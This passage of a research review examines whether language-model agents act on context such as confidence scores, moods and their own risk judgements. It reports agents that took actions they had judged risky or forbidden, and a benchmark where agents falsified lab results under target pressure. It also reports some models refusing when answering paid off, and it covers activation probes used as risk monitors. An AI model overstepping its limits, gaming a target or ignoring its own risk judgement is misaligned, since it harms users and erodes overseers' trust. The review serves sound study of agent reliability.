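The two studies differ in what information the model had besides the variable being tested. In Jia's experiment with the two commercial models, the surrounding context was nearly useless without the decisive field. In Somov and colleagues' experiments, the prompt still contained the student's answer, the evidence, the table or the program after the edit. This fits the earlier hypothesis that actions follow a variable unless the model can determine the answer without it.

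Khanzadeh's Project Ariadne found a similar contrast within one experiment, which reversed the first step of an agent's reasoning. The agent was based on GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how similar each new answer was to the original. The answer stayed nearly the same in 92% of general-knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but in only 20% of maths questions. When the edited step denied that humans cause global warming, the agent still reached almost exactly its original answer. It could recall the facts from training regardless of the first step, whereas a maths answer depends more on the earlier steps.

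Khanzadeh describes both a set of 500 questions and an audit of 30 reasoning traces, and it isn't clear which the percentages refer to. They can't all come from the 30 traces, because three groups with rates of 92%, 96% and 20% would need at least 40 traces in total. The difference between maths and science is large enough to be interesting, but its precision is unknown.

The table puts the clearest comparisons side by side.

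| What the experimenter changed | Other route to the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive field, gpt-5.4-mini (Jia) | Almost none | Followed the edit in 96% of cases |
| Decisive field, qwen3-max (Jia) | Almost none | Followed the edit in 53% of cases |
| Rubric, Qwen3-235B (Somov and colleagues) | Grading the answer without a rubric, which the other 11 models did with 27% accuracy | Followed the edit in 83% of cases |
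| Program trace, Qwen3-235B (Somov and colleagues) | Running through the program itself | Followed the edit in 17% of cases |
| First reasoning step, maths (Khanzadeh) | Redoing the calculation | Answer changed in 80% of cases |
| First reasoning step, science (Khanzadeh) | Facts learned in training | Answer changed in 4% of cases |

The two Qwen3-235B rows are the best evidence for the bypass explanation, because the model is the same and only the task differs. The model could probably work out the consequence of an edited trace. In a typical example, the program adds 1 to 3, stores the result as y, and returns twice y. The researchers changed y in the trace from 4 to 7, so the answer should have changed from 8 to 14. A model that correctly predicts the output of 71% of whole programs should be able to double 7. The edited trace is also plainly wrong about the program, so 8 is the more useful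 answer for a user who wants to know what the program returns.

The evidence from model size is more mixed. As Qwen models grew from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, their accuracy on programs rose from 26% to 71%, and the share of edited traces they followed fell from 26% to 17%, with some ups and downs in between. This is consistent with the idea that models that are better at programming rely less on the trace. But the Llama models followed edited traces more often as they grew, from 24% at 3 billion parameters to 47% at 70 billion, even though their accuracy also rose.

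Falcon-3 7B is another exception. It judged 93% of claims correctly without any checklist, so it had an excellent bypass, yet its verdict followed the edited checklist 83% of the time. The simple version of the hypothesis is therefore too strong, because some models follow a variable even when a bypass allows them to ignore it.

Even without a bypass, a model may not follow the edit, as happened with qwen3-max. Its scrambled fields carried an identifier from the wrong case, and it may have detected the mismatch. The models in the first study also had to infer what the edited structure implied, while Jia's could read the action directly. This must explain some of the difference between the studies, but how much can't be determined from their results.

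A better test would keep the model, the task and the wording the same and vary only the bypass. For the refund agent, the developer could run 100 suspicious claims with each risk score, first with the carrier's record and claim history in the prompt and then with neutral text of the same length in their place. Suppose the agent escalated these numbers of claims:

| | "Risk: 0.9" | "Risk: 0.2" | Effect of the score |
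|---|---|---|---|
| Case facts shown | 95 | 88 | 7 |
| Case facts replaced | 93 | 15 | 78 |

These invented results would support the bypass explanation, because the agent can use the score but mostly doesn't when it has the facts. If the effect were about 7 in both rows, the agent would be making little use of the score for some other reason, such as not understanding the scale. The first row would still be the one describing the agent in use.

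### Moods set in activations and in text

No single action is correct for a given mood, but an experimenter can still set the mood and see what changes. Researchers have done this in two quite different ways.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, set the emotion by changing the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They first gave Qwen3-8B the same tasks with different emotional labels and looked for internal features that differed. They then removed the labels and pushed the activations towards those features at varying strengths. They used three scales, valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal and dominance, which are much like the three mood numbers in Sentipolis.

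Their agent had separate modules for planning, for deciding whether to accept or revise a plan, and for carrying it out. On all three scales, its success rate rose at moderate settings and fell at extreme ones. The best dominance setting, slightly above neutral, raised success by 28.0% relative to the neutral agent. The best arousal setting raised it by 16.7%, and the best valence setting, slightly negative, raised it by 16.0%. Emotion affected planning and decisions more than execution. A test of only the two extremes could have missed the gains at moderate settings.

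Sun and colleagues chose the best settings after seeing the whole sweep, which tends to exaggerate gains. They also tested whether the effect depended on which features they changed. When they replaced the chosen features with random ones on a set of logic questions, the swing in performance along the valence scale fell from 34.1% to 3.4%. This is good evidence that the chosen features mattered on those questions, but they didn't run this test on the agent.

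Changing a model's activations alters its computation, so the model can't simply ignore the change as it could a mood written in the prompt. Sun and colleagues chose this method partly because earlier research had found models insensitive to numerical emotion values in prompts. Fu and colleagues' result with raw mood numbers in Sentipolis is consistent with that finding.

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, used text to set the model's emotion. The model imagined a scene that would provoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, without naming the emotion, and the scene stayed in its context while it played the Iowa Gambling Task. In this psychological test, the player draws 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay 100 dollars a draw but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay 50 dollars a draw and make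 money overall. The score is the number of draws from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones. In the main experiments, the researchers compared each emotion with a neutral condition and did not report varying its strength.

Induced emotion had no significant effect on the score on average, unlike in human studies of the same game. The scenes did affect the models' ratings of pleasantness and arousal, which differed clearly between emotions. Having the state in the context was not enough to change the decisions, as with the grid-world agents that held information they didn't act on.

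Anger, which produced the most concentrated ratings, changed how some agents played. In the simplest scaffold, which only listed past results, it made Qwen2.5-7B settle into repeating one deck about 11 rounds earlier. This effect is unlikely to be a chance result of testing 12 combinations of model and scaffold (p = 0.0003). But in the same scaffold, anger made GPT-oss-20b settle later. A developer who added "mood: angry" to make an agent more stubborn could therefore get the opposite result after changing the model. The changes in early play also did not reliably make later choices better or worse.

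The bypass explanation fits these results reasonably well. After a few dozen draws, the record of wins and losses is a much better guide to which deck to choose than an imagined scene, so an agent that reads the record has little reason to act on its mood. It is less clear whether the route explains why Sun and colleagues found larger effects, because the two studies also used different tasks and mostly different models. Setting the same mood both ways in one agent, at a range of strengths, would show how much the effect depends on whether the model can read the mood or has it imposed.

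## Does stated confidence decide whether an agent acts?

The refund agent's scaffold stores the line "confidence: 0.55", and a developer might expect the agent to escalate more often when this number is low. Experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether models behave this way, partly because researchers use the word "confidence" for three different quantities.

### Three things called confidence

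- Answer probability is the probability that the model's output gives to the answer it chooses. If the next word is "pay" with probability 0.8 and "escalate" with probability 0.2, the answer probability is 0.8. Researchers often rescale it to match how often such answers are right.
- The internal signal is a pattern in the model's activations that tracks how sure it is. Reading or changing it requires access to the model's weights.
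- Written confidence is the number or phrase the model produces when a prompt asks how sure it is. This is the one that scaffolds usually store, because it is text.

Written confidence, answer probability and the model's internal activations are related, but one can't stand in for another. Across the four models that Kumaran and colleagues studied, written confidence and answer probability correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43. Written confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for answer probability (0.5 is chance). In one of the models, a linear formula applied to the activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in written confidence and 58% of the variation in answer probability.

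Changing a model's internal confidence signal can change the confidence it writes down. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing activations along a "confidence" direction raised or lowered written confidence roughly in proportion to the push. But written confidence also depends on which answer the model has committed to. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) replaced a small Qwen model's answer with four kinds of substitute, including another accepted form of the correct answer. Written confidence fell by a similar amount each time, so whether the substitute was correct made little difference.

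### An internal signal that drives abstention

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence controls abstention, the decision not to answer. The refund agent's equivalent is escalating a claim. They used 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and another 1,000 to rescale the answer probabilities. The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, and the prompts told them to reply with a single number and no reasoning. The experiment had four phases:

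1. The model picks one of the four options. The researchers record its answer probability, then ask for its written confidence in a separate call.
2. The same questions gain a fifth option, which is to abstain. The prompt advises choosing it if no option is clearly correct.
3. The researchers strengthen or weaken the internal signal in Gemma and count how often it abstains.
4. The prompt tells the model to abstain if its confidence is below a threshold, which ranges from 0% to 100%.

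In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. The researchers modelled each decision with a logistic formula:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty

Here "confidence" is the answer probability from the first phase, before abstaining was an option. For GPT-4o, a fit using confidence alone gave b₀ = 2.75 and b₁ = −4.87, which predicts that it abstains about 58% of the time at a confidence of 0.5 and about 16% of the time at 0.9. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how well Wikipedia covered it. The paper reports that GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, although the coefficients for confidence alone put that point at 56%.

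The evidence so far is correlational. In the third phase, the researchers intervened on Gemma's activations. From questions Gemma had answered correctly, they took 25 on which it strongly preferred a real option to abstaining and 25 on which that preference was weak. They subtracted the average activations of the weak group from those of the strong group, then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of them. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

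In a mediation analysis, about 67.1% of the effect came from a shift in probability from the abstain option to the real options. This was −0.55 of a total effect of −0.82 on the log-odds scale of the logistic formula. Another 26.2% came from a change in how confidence translated into abstention.

The swing in abstention is stronger evidence than the 67.1%. The shift used as the mediator includes the probability of the abstain option, and Gemma abstained whenever that option was the most probable, so the mediator partly measures the outcome itself. The steering direction may carry a general readiness to answer as well as confidence in a particular answer, because the researchers chose its questions by how strongly Gemma preferred answering to abstaining.

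In the fourth phase, all four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not follow the thresholds exactly as instructed. When GPT-4o's answer probability was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%, although the instruction implies that this should happen at 80%. Gemma largely ignored the original prompt, abstaining on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

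Written confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for answer probability. The written number couldn't have caused the abstention, because it came from a separate call and wasn't in the context when the model decided. More likely, the internal signal influenced both, just as the facts of a refund claim can produce both the risk score and the decision.

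These models answered without reasoning first. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) ran a similar test on reasoning models and found that, in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, models abstained more often on questions they had previously got wrong than on those they had got right.

### Penalties that barely change the decision

A confident agent should still hold back if the penalty for a mistake is large enough. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a method called RiskEval. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining scores 0, with λ ranging from 0.1 to 100. The model gives its answer and its written confidence in the same reply.

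If the model's confidence is c, answering has an expected score of

c × 1 − (1 − c) × λ

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence c is greater than λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. A model that is 80% sure should expect to lose 1.2 points by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 10), so it should abstain. At 95% it should expect to gain 0.45 points. The threshold is 0.09 for a penalty of 0.1 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The prompt does not include the threshold.

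Wang and colleagues tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions), graduate-level science questions and school maths problems. The models barely abstained more often as the penalty grew, even on the hardest questions. Their written confidence also stayed about the same, which is reasonable because a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. Adding an instruction to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

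The researchers also measured policy consistency, the share of questions on which the model's decision matched the optimal rule applied to its own stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, policy consistency ranged from 12% to 62%. The researchers then replaced the models' decisions with those the rule gives for the same stated confidence. The table shows five of the ten models. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, where λ is the penalty, so −0.5 at a penalty of 10 means a loss of 5.5 points per question.

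| Model | Average written confidence | Policy consistency | Score from the model's decisions | Score with the rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking version | 0.76 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

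The rule improved the scores of all ten models, so their stated confidence contained information that their decisions didn't use. But a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0, better than any of the ten did with the rule. Most of the gain therefore came from answering less often rather than from picking out the questions worth answering. On the science questions, three models scored slightly above zero with the rule at the same penalties, the best at 0.007. On school maths, the rule slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score, averaged over all penalties, because its stated confidence understated how often it was right.

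High policy consistency isn't always a good sign either. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most consistent model because it often stated confidence so high that the rule also favoured answering. It was wrong on most of the questions, so it lost heavily even with the rule.

### Why the two results can both hold

An agent abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. Kumaran and colleagues changed the confidence in their steering experiment, while Wang and colleagues changed the stakes, which should have moved the threshold. A refund agent could act on its confidence without adjusting its threshold to the stakes. For example, it might escalate whenever its confidence was below about 60%, whether the claim was for $4 or $4,000.

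The instructed thresholds are harder to reconcile, because they did change how often Kumaran and colleagues' models abstained. One difference is that those prompts stated the threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to work it out from the penalty. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) treats working this out as a separate skill and isolates it with a gambling task that requires expected-value reasoning but no factual knowledge. The models it tested also made the opposite mistake, refusing some questions even when the penalty was so low that a random guess would have had a positive expected score.

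Working out the threshold can't be the whole problem, because stating it directly had almost no effect in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026). In the main test, 12 checkpoints (saved training stages) from four families of small open models answered short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. In eight other models with up to 32 billion parameters, the change was between −0.6 and +4.8 points.

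Format may explain part of the difference. Kumaran and colleagues listed abstaining as another numbered option. Wang and colleagues mentioned "ABSTAIN" in the scoring rule but then told the model to provide its best answer, which may have encouraged it to answer anyway. Even in the first study, models followed the threshold imprecisely. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, although a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

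### Bets and searches

Besides abstaining, an agent can act on doubt by choosing which side of a bet to take. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models how likely future events were, then had them bet up to $100 at a prediction market's odds. A model that puts an event at 60% should bet against it if the market puts it at 80%. The models bet on the side their own estimates favoured at most 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in most cases. Six of the seven had always chosen the right side in a warm-up with a fair coin, so most could do the task.

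Some of these bets may be more sensible than they look, because the market's odds are evidence and a model might have changed its estimate after seeing them. The models were told to bet in line with their beliefs, but they weren't asked for a new estimate alongside the bet.

In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Pal and colleagues gave the models trivia questions and a search tool. They told the models in the prompt that the tool was reliably correct and to use it only when unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was lower, but the relationship was close to zero for Mistral's written confidence and Llama's answer probability.

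Better-calibrated models did not act much more consistently. Across the betting and search tests and a third test in which users challenged the models' answers, the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17. Seven models are too few to estimate this precisely, but on this result developers have little reason to treat good calibration as evidence that an agent uses its confidence score.

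### Overwriting the number

None of the main experiments by Kumaran, Wang or Pal and their colleagues changed a written confidence value that the model could see. Three other studies come closer to testing the refund agent's "confidence: 0.55".

Moon showed each model its own earlier answer with a sentence giving the probability that it was correct, which ranged from 20% to 95%. The prompt also stated a threshold and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the displayed probability is 70%, the model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. If it is 20% or 95%, the correct choice is the same at both thresholds. Moon combined these cases in one score:

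score = fall in answering when the threshold should matter − fall in answering when it should not

The score is based on how much the probability of answering drops as the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It equals the drop in cases where the threshold should matter minus the drop in the other cases. For example, if the probability falls from 0.70 to 0.62 where the threshold should matter and from 0.50 to 0.46 elsewhere, the score is 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0.

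The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037, so they hardly applied the threshold. Their response to the displayed probability varied much more. The OLMo 3 models gave it far more weight than they gave their own assessment of the answer, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted the two about equally, and OLMo 2 barely responded to it. A confidence line could therefore influence one agent and have almost no effect on another, even though neither would follow a written rule such as "escalate below 0.7".

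When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average score rose to 0.182, which fits the bypass explanation. The larger Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better with the question present, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 on a test of 20 questions. But these two models did not apply the same rule to their own uncertainty. When they had to judge their own answers without a supplied probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

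*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) edits confidence numbers that the model wrote itself. The researchers took problems that a model had solved in some attempts and failed in others. They cut a failed solution off just after a chosen step, set the confidence tags for that step to 95%, 50% or 10%, and let the model continue. Including comparison runs that kept the original tags, the experiment produced 27,568 continuations from four models. The paper concludes that the injected tags influence how models continue, even though the tags models write themselves rarely reflect their errors. This is the most direct evidence that written confidence can affect behaviour, but the experiment tested how a model continues a solution, not whether an agent takes an action such as making a payment.

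In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao and Pandey (2026) had a second model score each of an agent's tool calls, and the scaffold returned the score to the agent with the tool's result. Success rates rose by 0.119 and 0.137 on benchmarks that ran the agent's actions. To check whether the values mattered, they also returned random scores. The real scores did better than the random ones by 0.078 where mistakes produced no visible error.

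A second model's score is more useful here than the agent's stated confidence because it adds information. On difficult coding tasks, the second model's score separated good calls from bad ones with an AUC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence.

### When the action moves and the number does not

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) changed the evidence around the confidence value but not the value itself. Twelve models played an analyst whose client asks for a prediction no one can reliably make, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. Each model could give a probability, search the web or decline to answer. Aggarwal counted giving any probability as committing.

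The models committed on 6.5% of the bare questions and on 54.0% of those that came with a full panel of market indicators. The probabilities they stated hardly changed, with their average distance from 50% rising from 4.7 to 7.7 points. A developer who monitored only these probabilities would have missed a large change in behaviour.

Even an answer of 51% counted as a commitment, so many of these commitments were mild. When Aggarwal counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50%, the rate with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 7.5%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether an agent chooses to answer than about whether it makes reckless predictions.

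A separate test on 24 market events replaced every figure in the panel with values from other dates. The models committed 36.8% of the time with this altered panel, 37.6% with the real one and 24.5% with a shorter display. (The paper's summary describes the shorter display as having no panel, but the methods section lists four market figures in it.) Most of the increase came from three Claude models, which committed 1.4% of the time with the shorter display and 40.3% with either full panel. Four models never committed, and three did so nearly every time.

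This matters for scaffolds that put many state variables in the prompt, because a block of official-looking values might make some agents more likely to act, whatever the values are. Swapping in the values from another claim would show whether this happens with the refund agent.

The models did hold back when they labelled a question irreducibly uncertain. When the prompt told them to classify the question before choosing an action, they gave it that label about 90% of the time with the full panel. Across the bare and full-panel questions, they committed in only 4 of the 910 cases with that label. The instruction to classify lowered overall commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough lowered it only to 47.6%.

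The label may have worked so well because it nearly names the action. The option to decline described the question as an unpredictable outcome that no tool could resolve, so writing "irreducible" came close to choosing that option. A confidence of 0.55 indicates much less clearly what to do. The instruction alone may also have prompted the model to decline, since Aggarwal found in pilot runs that an explicit "unknowable" option suppressed the effect of the panel. Replacing "irreducible" with "resolvable" after the model has written it, and then letting the model choose, would show how much the label itself contributes.

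## Does a judgement of risk stop a risky action?

Suppose a developer describes the refund claim to the agent's model in a separate call and asks whether paying would be a mistake. If the answer is yes, the developer might expect the same model to escalate the claim when handling it. Several studies have tested this by giving a model the same situation twice, once as a question about an action and once as a choice of what to do.

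### Knowing about a risk and avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, collected 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting a user's files without checking whether they mattered. The runs came from ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model plays the part of the tools. The researchers turned each run into three tests:

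- Knowledge: the model reads a short, abstract description of the situation and the action, and says whether the action is risky.
- Identification: the model reads the detailed record of the run and says whether it is risky.
- Execution: the model takes over the run just before the risky action and chooses what to do next. It passes only if another model gives its choice the top safety score.

The table shows pass rates in percent for five of the nine models. The last two columns repeat the execution test with added safeguards.

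| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | With a safety prompt | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7 | 88.4 | 18.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4 | 99.4 | 60.4 | 18.6 | 49.1 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | 81.1 | 9.1 | 53.6 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 88.4 | 15.6 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8 | 78.4 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 45.4 |

Models that were better at spotting risks were not reliably better at avoiding them. GPT-4 identified the fewest risks of the nine models, but only Claude 3 Opus acted safely more often than it did.

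The real gap is probably smaller than the measured one. Every run in the knowledge and identification tests was risky, so a model that labelled everything risky would have scored 100%. The execution test had a stricter pass mark and started from points where agents had already gone wrong, so its low pass rates are for hard cases.

The safeguards are informative because they put the judgement into the agent's context. The verifier, a separate call to the same model, reads an abstract summary of the proposed action and criticises the action if it looks risky. The agent then proposes another action. Across eight models, the average pass rate rose from 14% to 45% with the safety prompt and to 69% with the verifier. A critique also contains advice about what to do instead, so these results don't show how much the judgement alone contributed.

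### What newer models do

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes the safe cases that the 2025 study lacked. The agents in this study operate a computer through its screen. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. According to one page, the hot tub runs at 40 °C. According to another, Mei Lin is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. In the safe version of this task, the tub runs at 32 °C.

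When the researchers showed models the relevant pages and asked whether to go ahead, those that reasoned first answered STOP on 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and only 9% to 15% of the safe twins. But when the same models did the tasks, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful actions, and they had answered STOP to 81% to 89% of those.

Some agents wrote the conflict down before going ahead. One build of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, but it also stated the conflict in nearly all the runs in which it stopped. The study's figures imply that among runs where this build stated the conflict, about four stopped for every one that went ahead. Stating the conflict was associated with stopping in this model, but it was far from a guarantee.

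The best proprietary models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out none of the harmful actions and completed 78% of the safe twins. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6.1-sol carried out 3.6% of the harmful actions and completed 84% of the safe twins. At high effort it carried out 0.2%, mostly because it ran out of steps, and completed 24% of the safe twins. Since each safe twin differs from its harmful counterpart in a single fact, Claude's choices must have depended on that fact, but the results don't show whether it affected them through an explicit judgement of risk.

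Pressure to reach a target can also lead a model to act in ways it later judges unethical. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent can't reach its goal through honest work. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial can meet its quota only by changing lab results. In a version of the benchmark that covers models from 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 never broke the rules, while Grok 4.20 broke them in 63% of runs. The other 11 models later judged between 61% and 96% of their own violations to be unethical. GPT-5.5, for example, judged 14 of its 17 violations unethical. However, judging afterwards is easier because the model can see the finished run and no longer has a target to meet.

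Many unsafe actions follow reasoning that never recognised the risk, so the model had no judgement of risk to override. This was the most common route to an unsafe action in *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models on 1,249 decision points and labelled both the reasoning and the action. Models that explicitly evaluated the risk generally acted more safely, but about half of Llama 3.1 8B's actions were still unsafe after it had spelled out the consequences. The reasoning labels are only moderately reliable, since the judging models agreed with human annotators on 68% of them.

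Training can change the size of the gap between a model's judgements and its actions. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared small open models on moral dilemmas. OLMo-3 7B took an action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Tulu 3 start from the same pretrained weights, but only Meta's version showed a gap. The models could reason before judging but had to choose an action with a single letter, which may have created part of the gap. When the two models with a gap reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices moved towards their own judgements.

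### Why reading a value does not show that the model uses it

A model that judges an action unsafe and then takes it might have lost the relevant information by the time it acts. Or it might still have the information without letting it affect the choice. Researchers can look for the information with a probe, a simple formula that predicts a property from a model's activations:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

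The h values are the activations, and the researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on labelled examples. If the probe's score separates safe from unsafe cases in examples they didn't use for fitting, the activations contain information about safety.

A model's activations may contain a judgement of risk that the model doesn't use. Imagine that the refund agent's network computes two activations, h₁ and h₂, before it answers. Both are high for suspicious claims, but the rest of the network uses only h₁, and the agent escalates a claim when h₁ exceeds 0.5. A probe on h₂ would predict fraud very well. It would also predict escalation, because h₁ and h₂ rise and fall together. Yet setting h₂ to zero wouldn't change which claims the agent escalates. A more accurate probe wouldn't reveal this, because its accuracy doesn't depend on whether the network uses h₂. The log of 1,000 refund claims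 had the same problem, and the solution is again to change the value and rerun the model.

Experiments have found this separation in real networks. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts from Gemma 2 9B's activations whether a statement is true. They split the activations into thousands of features and removed small groups of them. Removing features that the probe used and that the model's answer was also sensitive to changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number that affected mainly the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

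A property can also be easiest to read in a part of the network where it has no effect. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe read a conversation partner's expertise best at layer 8, but changing the activations there did not affect the output. Changes began to have an effect near layer 36. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found activations in an image model that changed its count of objects even though a probe could read little about the count from them.

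This limits what we can conclude from a risk monitor built on activations. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) used a probe to predict the risk of an agent's next tool call from its activations. They then removed the features the probe relied on most and checked whether its prediction changed. They point out that this tests the monitor and does not establish what causes the model to call the tool. Such a monitor can still give useful warnings as long as its predictions are accurate.

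### Pushing the judgement and pushing the action

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, used a probe and interventions to find out why a model's actions can differ from its judgements. Their models worked in a simulated office on tasks about code, data and access rights. Each prompt contained a user's request, a list of facts and some tools. In the main cases, the requested tool call would work but a stated policy forbade it. If the call would have failed, a model might have avoided it for that reason alone.

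The models were Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2 24B, all open models whose activations researchers can read and change. In one prompt, the model labelled a forbidden call ALLOW or BLOCK. In another, it chose between that call and the alternatives. Qwen correctly judged that the call should be blocked but still preferred it in 16 of the 60 test scenarios. Mistral did so in 35 and Gemma in all 60.

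No tool call actually ran. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the forbidden call:

preference = log(probability of the forbidden call) − log(summed probabilities of the alternatives)

They adjusted each probability for the length of the call, so that long calls didn't look unlikely just because they contained more words.

To check whether the models had lost the safety information, the researchers trained a probe on activations from the judgement prompt and applied it unchanged to activations from the action prompt. They removed the words ALLOW and BLOCK and tested the probe on kinds of policy that were not in its training data. Its AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used earlier, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. These scores come from the best layer in each model, chosen after the results were known, so they are biased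 somewhat upward. Still, the information was present in the activations when the model chose its action, which is expected because the action prompt contains the same facts.

Chen and colleagues then pushed the network's activations along two directions worked out from training scenarios. Pushing h, the list of activations at some point in the network, along a direction v means replacing it with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and letting the network continue from there. The judgement direction was the one that most efficiently moved the label from ALLOW towards BLOCK. The action direction was the one that most efficiently lowered the preference for the forbidden call. They scaled both directions to the same size, applied each at the last word of the prompt, and measured the shifts in log-probability.

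| Model | Judgement push: shift towards BLOCK | Judgement push: fall in preference for the forbidden call | Action push: fall in preference for the forbidden call | Ratio of the two falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.88 | 0.0020 | 0.0951 | 2.1% |
| Gemma | 42.66 | −0.0017 | 0.0457 | 3.6% |
| Mistral | 6.52 | 0.0007 | 0.0641 | 1.0% |

The judgement push changed the judgement in every model, but its effect on the action was only 1.0% to 3.6% as large as the action push's. These percentages ignore the direction of the effect. In Gemma, the push towards BLOCK made the forbidden call very slightly more likely. At other push strengths, the percentage stayed below 11%.

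The action push is a demanding standard because the researchers designed it to move exactly the quantity they were measuring. Its effect was also modest. For Qwen, it lowered the preference score by 0.0951, which reduces the ratio between the forbidden call and the alternatives by about 9%. A change of this size might not alter which call the model would make.

A single direction might miss some of the ways the judgement affects the action, so the researchers also compared a set of 16 directions for the judgement with a set of 16 for the action. At the layer they used for Qwen, the two sets overlapped by 2.5%, compared with 0.3% for random sets. They then removed the part of the action direction that lay within the judgement set and scaled the remainder back to full size. In Mistral, the remainder worked as well as the original direction. Evidently, Mistral's action can change in ways that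 have little to do with its judgement.

Pushing Gemma away from the forbidden call even moved its judgement the wrong way, shifting the label towards ALLOW in all 60 cases. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a related result for harmful requests, where pushing activations along a "refusal" direction tended to make models refuse without changing whether they judged the request harmful. These findings strengthen the suspicion that Kumaran and colleagues' steering changed Gemma's readiness to answer as well as its confidence.

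### When the written label changes

In the experiments so far, the judgement and the action were in separate prompts, which might explain why one had so little effect on the other. Chen and colleagues therefore put both into a single text, where the model reached the line "Safety judgment: BLOCK" before choosing its final action. They pushed the activations just before the word BLOCK, which strongly shifted the judgement in all three models. The push hardly changed the later action, and its effect there was statistically indistinguishable from that of a random push of the same size.

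But the researchers kept the written label fixed at BLOCK, whatever the push did to the model's judgement, so they measured a controlled direct effect. If the judgement normally affects the action by changing what the model writes, this design would hide that effect.

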